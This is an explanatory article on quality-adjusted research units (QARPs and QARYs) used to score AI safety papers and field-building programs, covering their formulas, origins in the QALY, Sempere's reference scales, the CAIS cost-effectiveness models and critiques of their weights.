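# Quality-adjusted research units for scoring AI safety papers and programs

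## What a quality-adjusted research unit is and why people use one

A quality-adjusted research unit is a common measure for AI safety research, which is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It lets an evaluator add up different pieces of work and compare the totals. Papers in the field differ enormously in value, so a plain count is a poor guide to their total value. The evaluator instead starts with an amount of research, in papers or years of labour, and multiplies it by weights for how good the work is, how much its topic matters and what share of it would not have happened anyway. The two main versions are the quality-adjusted research paper (QARP), which counts output, and the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which counts labour.

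A funder may have to choose between an organization that wrote twelve papers and a course that trained forty students. Papers and students can't be compared directly, and the funder values both only as ways to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Funding affects that risk indirectly. It pays for research labour, or for training that leads to labour later, and that labour produces papers. Other researchers, companies or governments use some of the findings, and some of that use lowers the risk.

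An evaluator can measure any link in the chain. QARYs measure labour, and QARPs measure papers. Citations and changed decisions are evidence of use. The last link is risk reduction, which evaluators estimate directly, often in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

To compare the two applicants, the funder has to convert their outputs to the same measure, such as research years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the twelve papers took six researchers two years, or 12 research years. Suppose also that four of the forty students become safety researchers, but two would have done so without the course. If the other two stay in the field for five years each, the course has added 10 research years. These totals don't yet account for how able the researchers are, what they work on, or whether the six who wrote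 the papers would have found other funding.

### The formula

The weights answer those remaining questions. In its generic form the calculation is:

**units = sum over all items of (amount × quality × relevance × counterfactual share)**

An item is a paper or a person's stretch of work. The quality weight is its worth relative to a reference item, which has the value 1 by definition, for work on the same topic. The relevance weight is the rate at which the evaluator would trade work on this topic for work on a reference topic. The counterfactual share is the part of the result that would not have happened without whoever is claiming credit. Here is a made-up organization with three papers:

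| Paper | Amount | Quality | Relevance | Counterfactual share | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Total | 3 | | | | 0.87 |

Paper A is as good as the reference paper, but a rival group was close to the same result. Paper B is modest work that almost nobody else would have done. Paper C is the best of the three but contributes the least, because its topic has little to do with safety and other people would probably have reached the same result. If the three papers cost $600,000, the organization produced 1.45 units per million dollars.

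Because the weights multiply, an error in any one of them changes the paper's score by the same proportion. If paper C's relevance should have been 0.8, the paper is worth 0.40 units and the organization's total rises by a third, to 1.17.

### Why the units have to be additive

Dividing a score by cost, as in the last example, makes sense only if the score is additive. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, calls a unit additive when twice as much of it is twice as good, or twice as bad. Malaria deaths averted are additive, but the h-index is not. A researcher or group has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each, but they don't have eleven papers with at least eleven citations each.

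Suppose two organizations each have a $1 million budget and ten papers with ten citations apiece. Each has an h-index of 10, or 10 per million dollars. If they merge, the new organization has twenty papers with ten citations apiece and a $2 million budget. Its h-index is still 10, so the ratio falls by half even though the papers and the combined budget are the same. With an additive unit, the total would double along with the budget, and the ratio would not change.

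Elo ratings, used in chess, fail for a different reason. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful, and it predicts who will win. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000, and rating points per dollar of salary would be an arbitrary number.

Sempere grants that non-additive scores are much easier to create and still work for ranking or for noticing improvement. A funder can use one to judge which of two papers is better, but not whether twelve papers justify their budget.

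The values of separate papers don't always add up, even if the research unit is defined as additive. Two papers that prove the same theorem might each be worth 1 unit alone but little more than 1 together. The evaluator can correct the total by giving the second paper a counterfactual share near zero, but then that paper's score depends on which other papers exist.

### Where the idea came from

The quality-adjusted research unit takes its name and arithmetic from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in health economics. One QALY is a year in perfect health, and ten years in a state with a weight of 0.5 make five QALYs. In *Quantifying life*, MacKillop and Sheard (2018) trace the QALY's rise in Britain to a problem much like the funder's. From the late 1960s the cost of the National Health Service was climbing and the Treasury wanted to know what the money produced, but output in health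 was far harder to measure than output in transport or defence. In 1986 the economist Alan Maynard was still pointing to the large sums spent on intensive care for newborns while thousands of patients waited for cheap hip replacements. Counts tied to one disease, such as cases of measles or of liver failure, don't help with such a choice.

QALYs are additive because of a deliberate value judgement. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sums it up as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that a gain counts the same whoever receives it and however it comes about. Multiplying quality by time further assumes, for instance, that people value a state of health equally however long it lasts, and that they are indifferent between one certain extra year and an even chance of two years or none. Research units rely on similar assumptions.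 A funder who sums expected QARPs treats one certain paper as equal in value to an even chance of two such papers or none.

The weights used for research have a weaker basis than those used in health. QALY weights run from 0 for death to 1 for full health, with negative values for states worse than death, and they usually come from surveys of public preferences. Basing health weights on such evidence took time. Martin Buxton, who tried an early index in an evaluation of heart transplants, told MacKillop and Sheard that it was too "crude" because its weights did not come from patients or the population. Research weights have no upper limit, and so far they come mostly from the judgement of whoever builds the model.

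80,000 Hours, a charity that gives advice on high-impact careers, applied similar accounting to labour. According to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), people who had changed their plans because of the charity would redirect at least 85 years of work over the following four years. The charity had spent 13 years of its own labour plus £147,000, enough to pay for about five more years. That is a return of nearly five to one before any weighting for quality. Quality entered the analysis only through the break-even point, which the charity would reach if the redirected years were about 20% more valuable than before.

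Later the staff built the weight into the count by rating each change of plan 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 for its expected counterfactual impact and adding the ratings. Two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 points. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said that ten changes rated 10 should be worth about as much as one rated 100, but that in practice the ratios were not exact. Estimating counterfactual impact was a larger problem. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, questioned some of the people whose changes were rated highest in more detail and estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. The charity dropped the points in 2019. One of the replacements was a count of discounted, impact-adjusted years of work, which is similar to the QARY.

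The QARP appeared in Sempere (2021), *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, which used it to score ten posts from the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One QARP is the worth of one particularly valuable paper. One of the posts reviewed AI safety charities, and to value the donations it had influenced, Sempere estimated how much research the reviewer's preferred organization had produced per dollar. It had produced 12 papers or projects with $3 million. Sempere guessed that each was worth 0.05 to 0.25 QARPs, for a total of 0.6 to 3, so a million dollars had bought at most one QARP. Sempere judged this too low, because an organization does more than publish, and built a second model in which everything besides papers was worth 2 to 20 times as much as the papers. That correction is larger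 than the whole uncertainty about the papers. Sempere called the estimates highly speculative but argued that they only have to beat the implicit estimates people would otherwise make.

The 2022 essay turned this one-off exercise into a general proposal with five steps:

1. Create narrow units, each suited to one type of project.
2. Evaluate projects in those units.
3. Create more general units, with conversion factors from the narrow ones.
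4. Resolve or quantify the big disputed questions on which conversions between distant causes depend, such as how heavily to discount the future.
5. Do more evaluations, more cheaply, with extra staff, crowdsourcing or software.

The third step is modelled on greenhouse gas accounting, in which an analyst counts tonnes of methane, then multiplies by about 30 to get the equivalent in carbon dioxide over a hundred years. Sempere wants to separate uncertainty about how much of something there is, which belongs in the narrow unit, from uncertainty about how good it is, which belongs in the conversion factor. Research units only partly separate the two. The number of papers is a plain quantity, but the quality and relevance weights are already judgements of worth, so the narrow unit includes some uncertainty about how good the research is.

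In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned models that score field-building programs in QARYs. These are courses, prizes, workshops and similar efforts to bring people into safety research or change what they work on. To account for the counterfactual share, the models estimate the QARYs expected with and without the program, then divide the difference by the cost. This sort of calculation can include both the forty students and the twelve papers' worth of labour. CAIS's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) presents the results as a way to "support — not determine" decisions, and notes that a program with a low score may still deserve a place in a portfolio.

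### Why measure partway along the chain

A funder could instead estimate the final benefit of research directly, without using research units. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) attempts this. Its low case multiplies 83 billion expected years of human life by a 1% chance that research succeeds and a 1% cut in the risk if it does, then divides by 10,000 researchers to get 830 life-years per researcher. Its median case uses 500 billion life-years, a 50% chance of a 5% cut, and 2,500 researchers, which gives 5 million life-years per researcher.

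The two answers differ by a factor of about 6,000, but very little of that gap affects the funder's choice between the organization and the course. The number of lives at stake is the same for both, and the chance that safety research as a whole makes a difference is roughly the same. These factors cancel when the funder compares two safety programs, so an intermediate unit leaves them out. The funder would need them to compare safety research with malaria nets.

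Direct estimates that start from the whole field have another weakness. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, divided the field's chance of averting disaster by its headcount. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, and that adding one more probably has a smaller effect, since 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. The objection is right, but it also applies to units per dollar. A program's past total divided by its past budget is an average too, and the next million dollars may buy fewer units.

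Intermediate units do have a clear advantage, which is that outsiders can check the parts. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025) scored YouTube channels with a unit related to the QARP, quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. These are minutes watched, multiplied by weights for the audience, how well the message comes across and how far it matches the evaluator's values. (GiveWell publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities, and Abramovitch and Chen hope to extend the approach to papers and field-building.) One creator, whose short videos had scored 18, replied that the viewing figures were too low by a factor of ten and the costs three times too high. With the creator's own data, the score was 389. Abramovitch stood by the higher costs because he counted unpaid time. If he is right about the costs and the creator is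 right about the viewing, the score is around 120. So the first published number was badly off, and someone with better viewing data could point that out in a comment. Nobody can correct an estimate of existential risk that way. However, all three scores use the same quality weights, which viewing data could not settle. The creator thought the weights of 0.1 for the short videos and 0.2 for the longer ones were far too low and proposed 1.0 and 2.7, while Abramovitch defended the originals and encouraged readers to put in their own.

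Feedback also comes sooner. A course organizer can find out within a few years how many graduates do safety research and on which topics, but, as Sempere notes, nobody can observe a change in existential risk. How much sooner depends on the unit. 80,000 Hours found that one of the systems it adopted in 2019 still lagged behind events, and that the new measures took a lot of staff time and seemed to miss a substantial part of the charity's impact. Many donors had not found the old points useful either.

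Impact per dollar equals units per dollar times impact per unit, and counting units gives only the first factor. If the organization produces three times as many units per dollar as the course, it is the better grant unless each of the course's units does more than three times as much good. The weights are meant to make all units about equally valuable, and critics of a particular unit usually argue that its weights fail to do so. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, accepts their three quality factors but rejects applying them to viewer-minutes if the real aim is to get people to take action. The funder's course could present the same problem. If its best graduates went into government, their work would add nothing to its total in QARYs, which count only research, but the course might still be the better use of the money.

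## Scoring papers against a reference paper

The simplest way to score a paper's quality is to compare it with another paper. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* describes the general method, which is to take a set of papers on one topic, give one from about the middle a value of 1, and estimate how many times as valuable each of the others is. Sempere calls this a rudimentary measure, but thinks it might be better than the h-index at identifying the most valuable authors. The earlier QARP scale has an example work at every level and covers much more than papers.

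### The scale

*Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* sets out eight levels:

| Value | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mQARPs | A thoughtful comment | A comment on the details of setting up a charity |
| 1 mQARP | A good post | A post on whether its author can do more about futures in which advanced AI comes soon or late |
| 10 mQARPs | An excellent post | *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* |
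| 100 mQARPs | A fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
| 1 QARP | A particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10 to 100 QARPs | A research agenda | The agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford |
| 100 to 1,000 QARPs or more | A foundational popular book | *Superintelligence*; *Thinking, Fast and Slow* |
| 1,000 QARPs or more | A foundational research work | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

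*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that some future technology could make the destruction of civilization the default outcome. Shannon's paper founded information theory.

Sempere wanted the levels to have both a relative meaning (an average good post is worth more than an average thoughtful comment) and an absolute one (it is worth about ten times more). Sums of scores depend on the absolute meaning, which Sempere described as a work in progress. If the numbers are right, ten papers like the one on Goodhart's law are worth one *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and so are 10,000 thoughtful comments. Ten million such comments would match Shannon. Someone who rejects that last equivalence may still agree with the order of every item in the table, but shouldn't add scores from opposite ends of it.

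One commenter on *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* suggested that the Goodhart paper belonged a level higher, at 1 QARP, because a version of it had won $5,000 in the 2018 AI Alignment Prize. The same commenter thought the scale overvalued research agendas and popular books. Another replied that a good agenda can turn many researchers towards more important topics, and that a pretty good paper on a hugely important topic is more valuable than an ingenious one on an unimportant topic. Sempere answered that the scale was under construction and that other people had also found the Oxford agenda overvalued.

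The placement of agendas could greatly change an organization's total. Sempere valued one AI safety organization's 12 papers at 0.6 to 3 QARPs in total. If the organization had also published one document that counted as a research agenda, that document would have been worth at least three times as much as all the papers together, and possibly more than a hundred times as much.

### Ten prize-winning posts

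Sempere first used the scale on the ten forum posts, which had won their prizes in 2017 and 2018. For most of them he described how the post might have had an effect, guessed the size of each step, and gave an 80% interval, meaning a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value. Where a post reported on a separate project, he usually scored the project and the write-up separately. The figures below are in mQARPs unless they have a dollar sign:

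| Subject of the post | Project | Write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by the winner of a donor lottery | 500 to 4,000 | 50 to 250 |
| A hiring round | −70 to −5 | 0 to 30 |
| Criticism of the charity Cool Earth | | −5 to 20 |
| An attempt to start an alternative-meat company | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| AI alignment research and charities | | 40 to 800 |
| Mental health as a cause | | 0 to 100 |
| A survey of effective altruists' priorities | | 0 to 20 |
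| Companies' animal welfare pledges | | 0 to 100 |
| A donation-matching drive | $130,000 to $230,000 | |
| A conference in Boston | $100 to $350,000 | $0 to $500 |

Sempere's summary table has slightly different ranges for the hiring round and the meat company. Sempere did not score the last two posts in QARPs because the money they had moved was easier to picture, and later said that this may have been the worse choice.

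The Effective Altruism Foundation's hiring round scored negative because it took time that people could have spent on research. The foundation made two job offers; one candidate declined and the other hire didn't work out. Sempere guessed that the round had taken the equivalent of 1 to 10 people working full time for two weeks, including the applicants' time, or 0.5 to 5 months of work. At 5 to 20 mQARPs a month, the loss came to a few dozen mQARPs. A commenter objected that the foundation had learned something valuable from the round, since it seemed to have moved to London partly as a result. Sempere accepted the point.

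The score for the write-up has a different problem, which is that Sempere's text gives the output of one hire as 5 to 20 mQARPs per year in one sentence and per month in another. He assumed that the write-up's advice had influenced 1 to 5 hiring rounds, each of which led to 0 to 3 hires who were 1% to 10% more effective and stayed for 0.5 to 3 years. The top of every range gives 4.5 extra years of one hire's output, which is 90 mQARPs at the yearly rate or 1,080 at the monthly rate. His total before dividing the credit, 0 to 100, matches the yearly rate, but he used the monthly rate for the hiring round itself. If he had used the monthly rate for both, the write-up could be worth up to twelve times its published score. One reader remarked that the upper bound looked low for something that improves other organizations' hiring, but didn't mention the rate.

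After reading the comments, Sempere counted three mistakes in his ten evaluations: he had neglected the lessons of the hiring round, scored the post on Cool Earth too low, and made too little allowance for harm from the donor lottery report. He called this error rate of about 30% "quite brutal" and said it was only a lower bound. The exercise had taken him perhaps 10 to 30 hours.

Errors of this sort are hard to find without outside readers. A forecaster can learn how far to trust a gut feeling by making many predictions and counting how many come true, but a QARP estimate has no outcome to check, so Sempere could only compare his estimates with other people's intuitions. He argued that comparing papers was still possible, and said he would rather have the post on animal welfare pledges than the one on the meat company, even though their intervals overlap. That is reasonable if both took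 the same effort. But he noted that someone might finish fifty projects worth 10 mQARPs each in the time that one elaborate project worth 100 takes. To choose between them, an evaluator needs to know how much better the larger project is.

### What $3 million bought

The estimate for the AI alignment post is the closest to a funder's problem. The post, written under the pseudonym Larks, compares what AI safety organizations published in 2018 with their budgets, to help donors choose between them. Its value therefore depends on how much it influenced donations and what that money bought.

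The calculation starts from the 12 papers that Larks's preferred organization had produced with $3 million, with co-authored papers counting as half. At 50 to 250 mQARPs, each was worth between half and two and a half times as much as the Goodhart paper. The remaining steps are as follows, in QARPs:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Value of papers per $1 million (12 papers, divided by 3) | 0.2 | 1 |
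| Add value outside papers, at 2 to 20 times the value of the papers | 0.6 | 21 |
| Multiply by the money moved, $100,000 to $1 million | 0.06 | 21 |
| Multiply by 0.5 to 1, because some donors would have given anyway | 0.03 | 21 |
| Divide by three, for Larks's share of the credit | 0.01 | 7 |

The last row is too wide to be an 80% interval because it assumes every factor is at the same extreme at once. If each range is itself an 80% interval, evenly spread on a log scale, and the factors vary independently, the combined 80% interval is about 45 mQARPs to 1.5 QARPs, with a middle value near 265 mQARPs. Sempere's published interval of 40 to 800 mQARPs has about the same low end, but its high end is roughly half as large.

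The division by three gives equal credit to Larks, the donor and the charity, which is a simple use of the Shapley value. The 0.5 in the previous step is more doubtful. When a donor would otherwise have supported another safety charity, the gain is only the difference between the two charities, so a factor of 0.5 assumes that the other charity was half as good. If it was nearly as good, the factor and the value of the review should both be close to zero.

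The guess about value outside papers has the largest effect on the answer. Without it, the middle value would fall from 265 mQARPs to 33. Sempere was asked what this extra value consisted of, and listed training that makes researchers more capable, unpublished knowledge, lessons from dead ends, and prestige. These are real benefits, but the range of 2 to 20 is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement. It also implies that papers make up only a third to a twentieth of the value an AI safety organization produces.

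Counting only papers would do little harm if every organization had the same multiplier, because the multiplier would cancel out of any comparison. There is no particular reason to expect that. Suppose one organization's papers are worth 2 QARPs and its other benefits add twice as much as its papers, for a total of 6. A second organization's papers are worth 1 QARP, but it trains many young researchers, and its other benefits add 20 times as much as its papers, for a total of 21. A funder who counts only papers would value the first organization at twice the second, when it is worth less than a third as much.

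A commenter, Misha Yagudin, thought the result for Larks looked strange next to the donor lottery's. In a donor lottery, people pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where to give it. This lottery's $100,000 in grants scored 500 to 4,000 mQARPs, while Larks had influenced at least as much in donations and scored 40 to 800. Sempere agreed that this was weird. He pointed out that Larks's review scored 100 to 2,000 mQARPs before he divided the credit, which is closer to the lottery's score, and attributed the rest of the gap to the promise of young organizations, the high cost of AI safety papers, and error. Dividing the credit explains less of the gap than it seems to, because he had also done this for the lottery's grants, using a multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5.

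### Output per month and comparison across causes

Sempere found a related inconsistency himself. For the lottery, he had assumed a new employee at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, produces 10 to 50 mQARPs a month. He calculated 2 to 15 for the AI safety organization. He suggested that ALLFED might really have been about five times as valuable per person while it was starting to grow, but noted that his intervals usually spanned more than a factor of five anyway.

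Sempere estimated the two rates differently. For ALLFED, he pictured an employee's month of work and asked himself how surprised he would be if it yielded less than 10 mQARPs or more than 50. He admitted that this left out benefits beyond direct output, such as training. For the safety organization, he started with the value of its papers and scaled up, this time assuming that they made up between a twentieth and half of the total value.

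Staff costs may explain the whole gap. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, the organization's 12 papers were worth about 1.3 QARPs and its total output about 8.5. At 5.5 mQARPs per person per month, that output would take about 130 years of labour, so a $3 million budget would leave only $23,000 per person per year. This is within the $20,000 to $40,000 salary range that Sempere assumed for the young organizations, but very low for machine learning researchers. If each person cost $100,000 a year, the same budget would pay for 30 years of labour, and the rate would be about 24 mQARPs per person per month, close to the middle of the range for ALLFED.

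Even if the two rates were reliable, they would not show which organization was the better place for a donation. Sempere scored each project within its own field and made no adjustment between fields, as long as the cause was an established one in effective altruism. He said a fairly valuable paper on AI alignment might, for example, be worth 20 times as much as a fairly valuable one on food security. With that factor, ALLFED's fivefold advantage per person would become a fourfold disadvantage. The right factor depends partly on facts and partly on values, such as how much weight to give to animals or to people who don't exist yet. Sempere left the problem unsolved, but said that if he continued, he would probably give each cause its own scale and let readers set the conversion factors.

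### The reference item moves

A scale like this needs a fixed reference, and Sempere's changed within a year. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which classifies the ways a metric stops working when people optimize for it too hard, is worth 0.1 QARP on the 2021 scale. In the next experiment, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to compare 15 works and used the same paper as the reference, with a value of 1. He picked it because it seemed to be of very high but not unattainable quality and was near the middle of the range. He added that further research could find a better reference, or that an evaluator could use several.

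Either choice is fine, but a score of 1 means different things on the two scales. Five units on the 2022 scale equal 0.5 QARPs on the 2021 scale, so an organization with 5 units has half the output of one with 1 QARP, even though its score is five times as high.

Dividing by ten corrects the unit, but the works may also have moved relative to each other. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, fitted a statistical model to the six researchers' answers, keeping the Goodhart paper at 1. The table puts the 2021 scale in the same unit and sets it beside the approximate values that the model gives for one of the researchers, Gavin Leech:

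| Work | 2021 scale, converted | Leech, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on setting up a charity | 0.001 | 0.000006 |
| *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | 1 | 1 |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | 10 | 3 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda | 100 to 1,000 | 20 |
| *Superintelligence* | 1,000 to 10,000 or more | 1,100 |
| *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 1,000 to 10,000 or more | 0.02 |
| *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* | 10,000 or more | 3,000 |

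The two columns give similar values for *Superintelligence* but differ by a factor of at least 50,000 for *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, even though the 2021 scale puts both books at the same level. For Shannon's paper, Moss also combined all six researchers' answers and got a 95% interval of 44 to 10,740, so the 2021 value of 10,000 or more is at the very top of that range. No single conversion factor can reconcile the two columns, so an evaluator who wants to use both has to go back to the individual works and decide which ratios to believe.

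Later in 2022, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) used references other than papers. Sempere asked researchers to value grants by the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In one method, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with "one year of Paul Christiano's work". Christiano is a prominent AI alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 basis points. That guess converts the value of every grant on the participant's list to basis points, so an error in it changes all the values by the same proportion.

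By then Sempere preferred to estimate risk reduction directly for important decisions, because readers can see and challenge each step, though he still thought relative values were useful for creating units. In a quick example, he estimated the risk reduction from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford at about 8 basis points using single numbers, and 52 after he switched to ranges and revised one input.

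## Counting weighted years of research labour

An evaluator needs a finished piece of work to give a QARP score. A funder deciding whether to pay for a summer course has nothing of the kind, because the students may not publish for years. The QARY gets around this by counting the labour that people are likely to do. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), which applies the CAIS models to courses and stipends, defines one QARY as a year of research labour (50 weeks of 40 hours) that meets six conditions:

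- The person is a research scientist, as opposed to a professor, engineer or student.
- Their ability is average for the machine learning research community.
- Their topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to keep models reliable when someone designs inputs to fool them.
- They are at their peak productivity.
- They do the work now.
- They stay in the AI profession.

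A year of labour that doesn't meet a condition still counts, but as more or less than one year. Scientist-equivalence and ability, like relevance, are exchange rates between hours of otherwise similar work. If an evaluator would give up ten hours of a scientist's time for one hour of a professor's, the professor's scientist-equivalence is 10. The remaining three weights are productivity as a fraction of its peak, a discount for delay, and the probability that the person is still working in AI.

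An evaluator can calculate a QARY total without reading, counting or rating any research. Two scientists with the same job, ability weight, topic and hours count for the same number of QARYs, even if one solves an important problem and the other spends the year on a dead end. Poor results don't lower a total unless someone later changes the weights.

### The career integral

The weights change over a career, so the models multiply them at each moment and add up the results:

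**QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt**

The integral runs for 60 years from the start of the program. Scientist-equivalence and ability are outside the integral because the formula treats them as constant. The program's benefit is the sum, over all participants, of the difference between the results with and without the program.

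The simplest example in the student evaluation is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so their scientist-equivalence is 0.02. They graduate in two years and work until year 60, for 58 years of research. With the program, every other weight is 1. Without it, they have the same chance of becoming scientists but work on topics with a relevance of 0. Each student therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and none without it. For all ten students, the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

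This program doesn't create any researchers, and all of its benefit comes from changing what people work on. The 11.6 QARYs is also an average over very unequal outcomes. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten students becomes a scientist, in which case the grant produces no QARYs. A single scientist would contribute 58.

In practice, the hard part is estimating what would happen without the program. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs that train or place people in the field, found that none had published a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programs that discuss the question rely on participants' self-reports.

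### One program, one weight at a time

The student evaluation applies the weights in stages, which makes it possible to see what each does. One of its programs, the ML Safety Student Scholarship, spends $50,000 on stipends for undergraduates who take up safety research:

| Stage | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 12 | 58 | |
| The stipends' own cost and number of students | 28 | 560 | × 10 |
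| Career prospects and role weights | 130 | 2,600 | × 5 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 | × 7 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 17 | 340 | ÷ 53 |

The first increase comes only from a lower cost per student. Each student still produces 1.16 QARYs at this stage, so a total of 28 implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each, compared with $20,000 each in the simple example.

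The second stage replaces the flat 2% with a series of probabilities. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, may get into a top PhD program, and then has to find a position at a strong research institution. Some become professors, who count for ten times as much as scientists. Together, these changes have about the same effect as raising each student's scientist-equivalence from 0.02 to 0.09.

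Relevance explains nearly all of the third increase, because the stipend students' average ability is about 1. CAIS considers some topics at least ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so a student who moves to one of them adds far more than in the simple example.

The evaluation doesn't separate the effects of the three weights in the last step, but the time discount must account for most of the reduction. In the models, research loses 20% of its value by default for each year of delay. For steady work from year 2 to year 60, this reduces 58 years to 2.9, a twentieth. For work that starts in year 8, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD, it reduces 52 years to 0.75, about a seventieth. The stipends' factor of 53 is between the two. Other programs fit this pattern. The last step divides the score of a fellowship for high school students by about 70, but that of a university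 group with PhD students, who do their research sooner, by only about 20.

The final 17 QARYs come to about 0.7 per student. In the model, a $2,000 stipend is therefore worth as much as eight months of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done today by an average scientist. Before the last step, the corresponding figure was 37 years.

The discount also limits how many QARYs one career can produce. An average scientist who started on the reference topic today and never retired would produce about 4.5 in total, so a higher figure per person requires weights above 1. In a comment on the EA Forum, Holton compared AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, with the CAIS results by assuming that each researcher it produced would cost $30,000 and do ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work. That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, almost the same as the stipends. But ten is more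 than twice what the average scientist would produce, so the comparison holds only if the camp's researchers are well above average or work on much more relevant topics.

### Professors, engineers and students

The models weight an hour of a professor's labour at 10, a scientist's at 1, and an engineer's or PhD student's at 0.1, so one hour from a professor counts as much as a hundred from a PhD student.

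These role weights strongly affect comparisons between programs that attract different people. The Center for AI Safety's evaluation of programs for professionals includes a social event at a machine learning conference and a competition that many engineers entered. The weights raised the event's score from 34,000 to 77,000 QARYs per $1 million and lowered the competition's from 1,800 to 690, which increased the ratio between them from 19 to 112.

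There is little evidence for these numbers. The models' defaults come from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff, and the student evaluation describes most of its assumptions as second-hand estimates made after "a short moment of thought". In a comment, Oliver Zhang of CAIS defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students, saying that it was broadly consistent with how selective scientist positions are, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average PhD student at graduation.

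I think both arguments are weak, because the weight is supposed to compare hours of labour. Selectivity depends on how many jobs there are, and the person who gets a job may be only slightly better than the runner-up. Citations accumulate, so someone with fifteen years of papers will have far more than a new graduate even if both do equally good work per hour. Senior researchers also get citations for papers on which their students did much of the work. If a professor's weight of 10 includes their students' output, counting the students separately at 0.1 counts some of that output twice.

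The professor's weight matters even for programs without professors, because some students will become professors. In the models, the average PhD graduate is worth about 0.67 scientists. As an invented example, suppose 5% of graduates become professors, 16% scientists and 10% engineers. The total is 0.5 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.67, and about three quarters of it comes from the professors. If a professor were worth 3 scientists instead of 10, the average graduate would be worth only 0.32.

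The student evaluation tests the role weights by making the gap between scientists and everyone else about three times larger or smaller. Only the university group's cost-effectiveness changes by a factor of three or more, and the evaluation calls its results surprisingly stable on a log scale. That stability helps a funder compare programs whose scores differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but it helps little when the scores differ by a factor of two.

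### How one year becomes 84

Both evaluations compare programs with a hypothetical grant of $500,000 that pays for one scientist to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The grant is worth 84 QARYs. A reader of the student evaluation found this confusing and wondered whether it included later effects, such as the scientist mentoring others. It doesn't, because the model assumes that the benefits stop when the funding does. The figure comes from four weights:

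**10 (ability) × 10 (relevance) × 0.9 (time discount) × 0.94 (productivity) ≈ 84**

The discount applies even to a grant that starts immediately, because the work takes a year. A reply in the comments describes productivity as very slightly below its peak, and 0.94 is the value needed to reach 84. Nothing is subtracted, because the model assumes the scientist would have worked on something with no relevance to safety without the grant.

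Valuing this year at 84 QARYs is a strong claim because the weights are exchange rates. A funder who accepts it should prefer this one year to 83 QARYs of average scientists' work on adversarial robustness, which would cost more than $40 million at the same price per scientist. A professor of the same ability working on the same topic would count for about 840 QARYs a year.

The second hypothetical grant pays a PhD student $250,000 over five years for the same kind of work, and is worth only 8.7 QARYs. The student also has an ability of 10 and a relevance of 10, but the role weight of 0.1 cancels one of these factors of 10. The reply in the comments gives a rough calculation: 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for the role × 5 years × 0.5 for the time discount, or 12.5. According to the reply, correcting errors in the rough numbers lowers this to 8.4, close to the published figure. However,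 a 20% discount averages 0.6 over five years, which raises the result. To get 8.7, the product of productivity, hours worked and the chance of staying in AI would have to average about 0.29.

The weights may also count some of the student's disadvantage twice. Together, the role weight and the productivity weight make an hour of a student's work midway through a PhD worth 0.05 of an hour from a scientist at peak productivity. If students have a low role weight because they are inexperienced, the productivity weight penalizes them again for the same reason. The scientist's grant scores 170 QARYs per $1 million and the student's scores 35, but the two would be equal if the student's role weight were 0.48.

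### The factor of ten for ability

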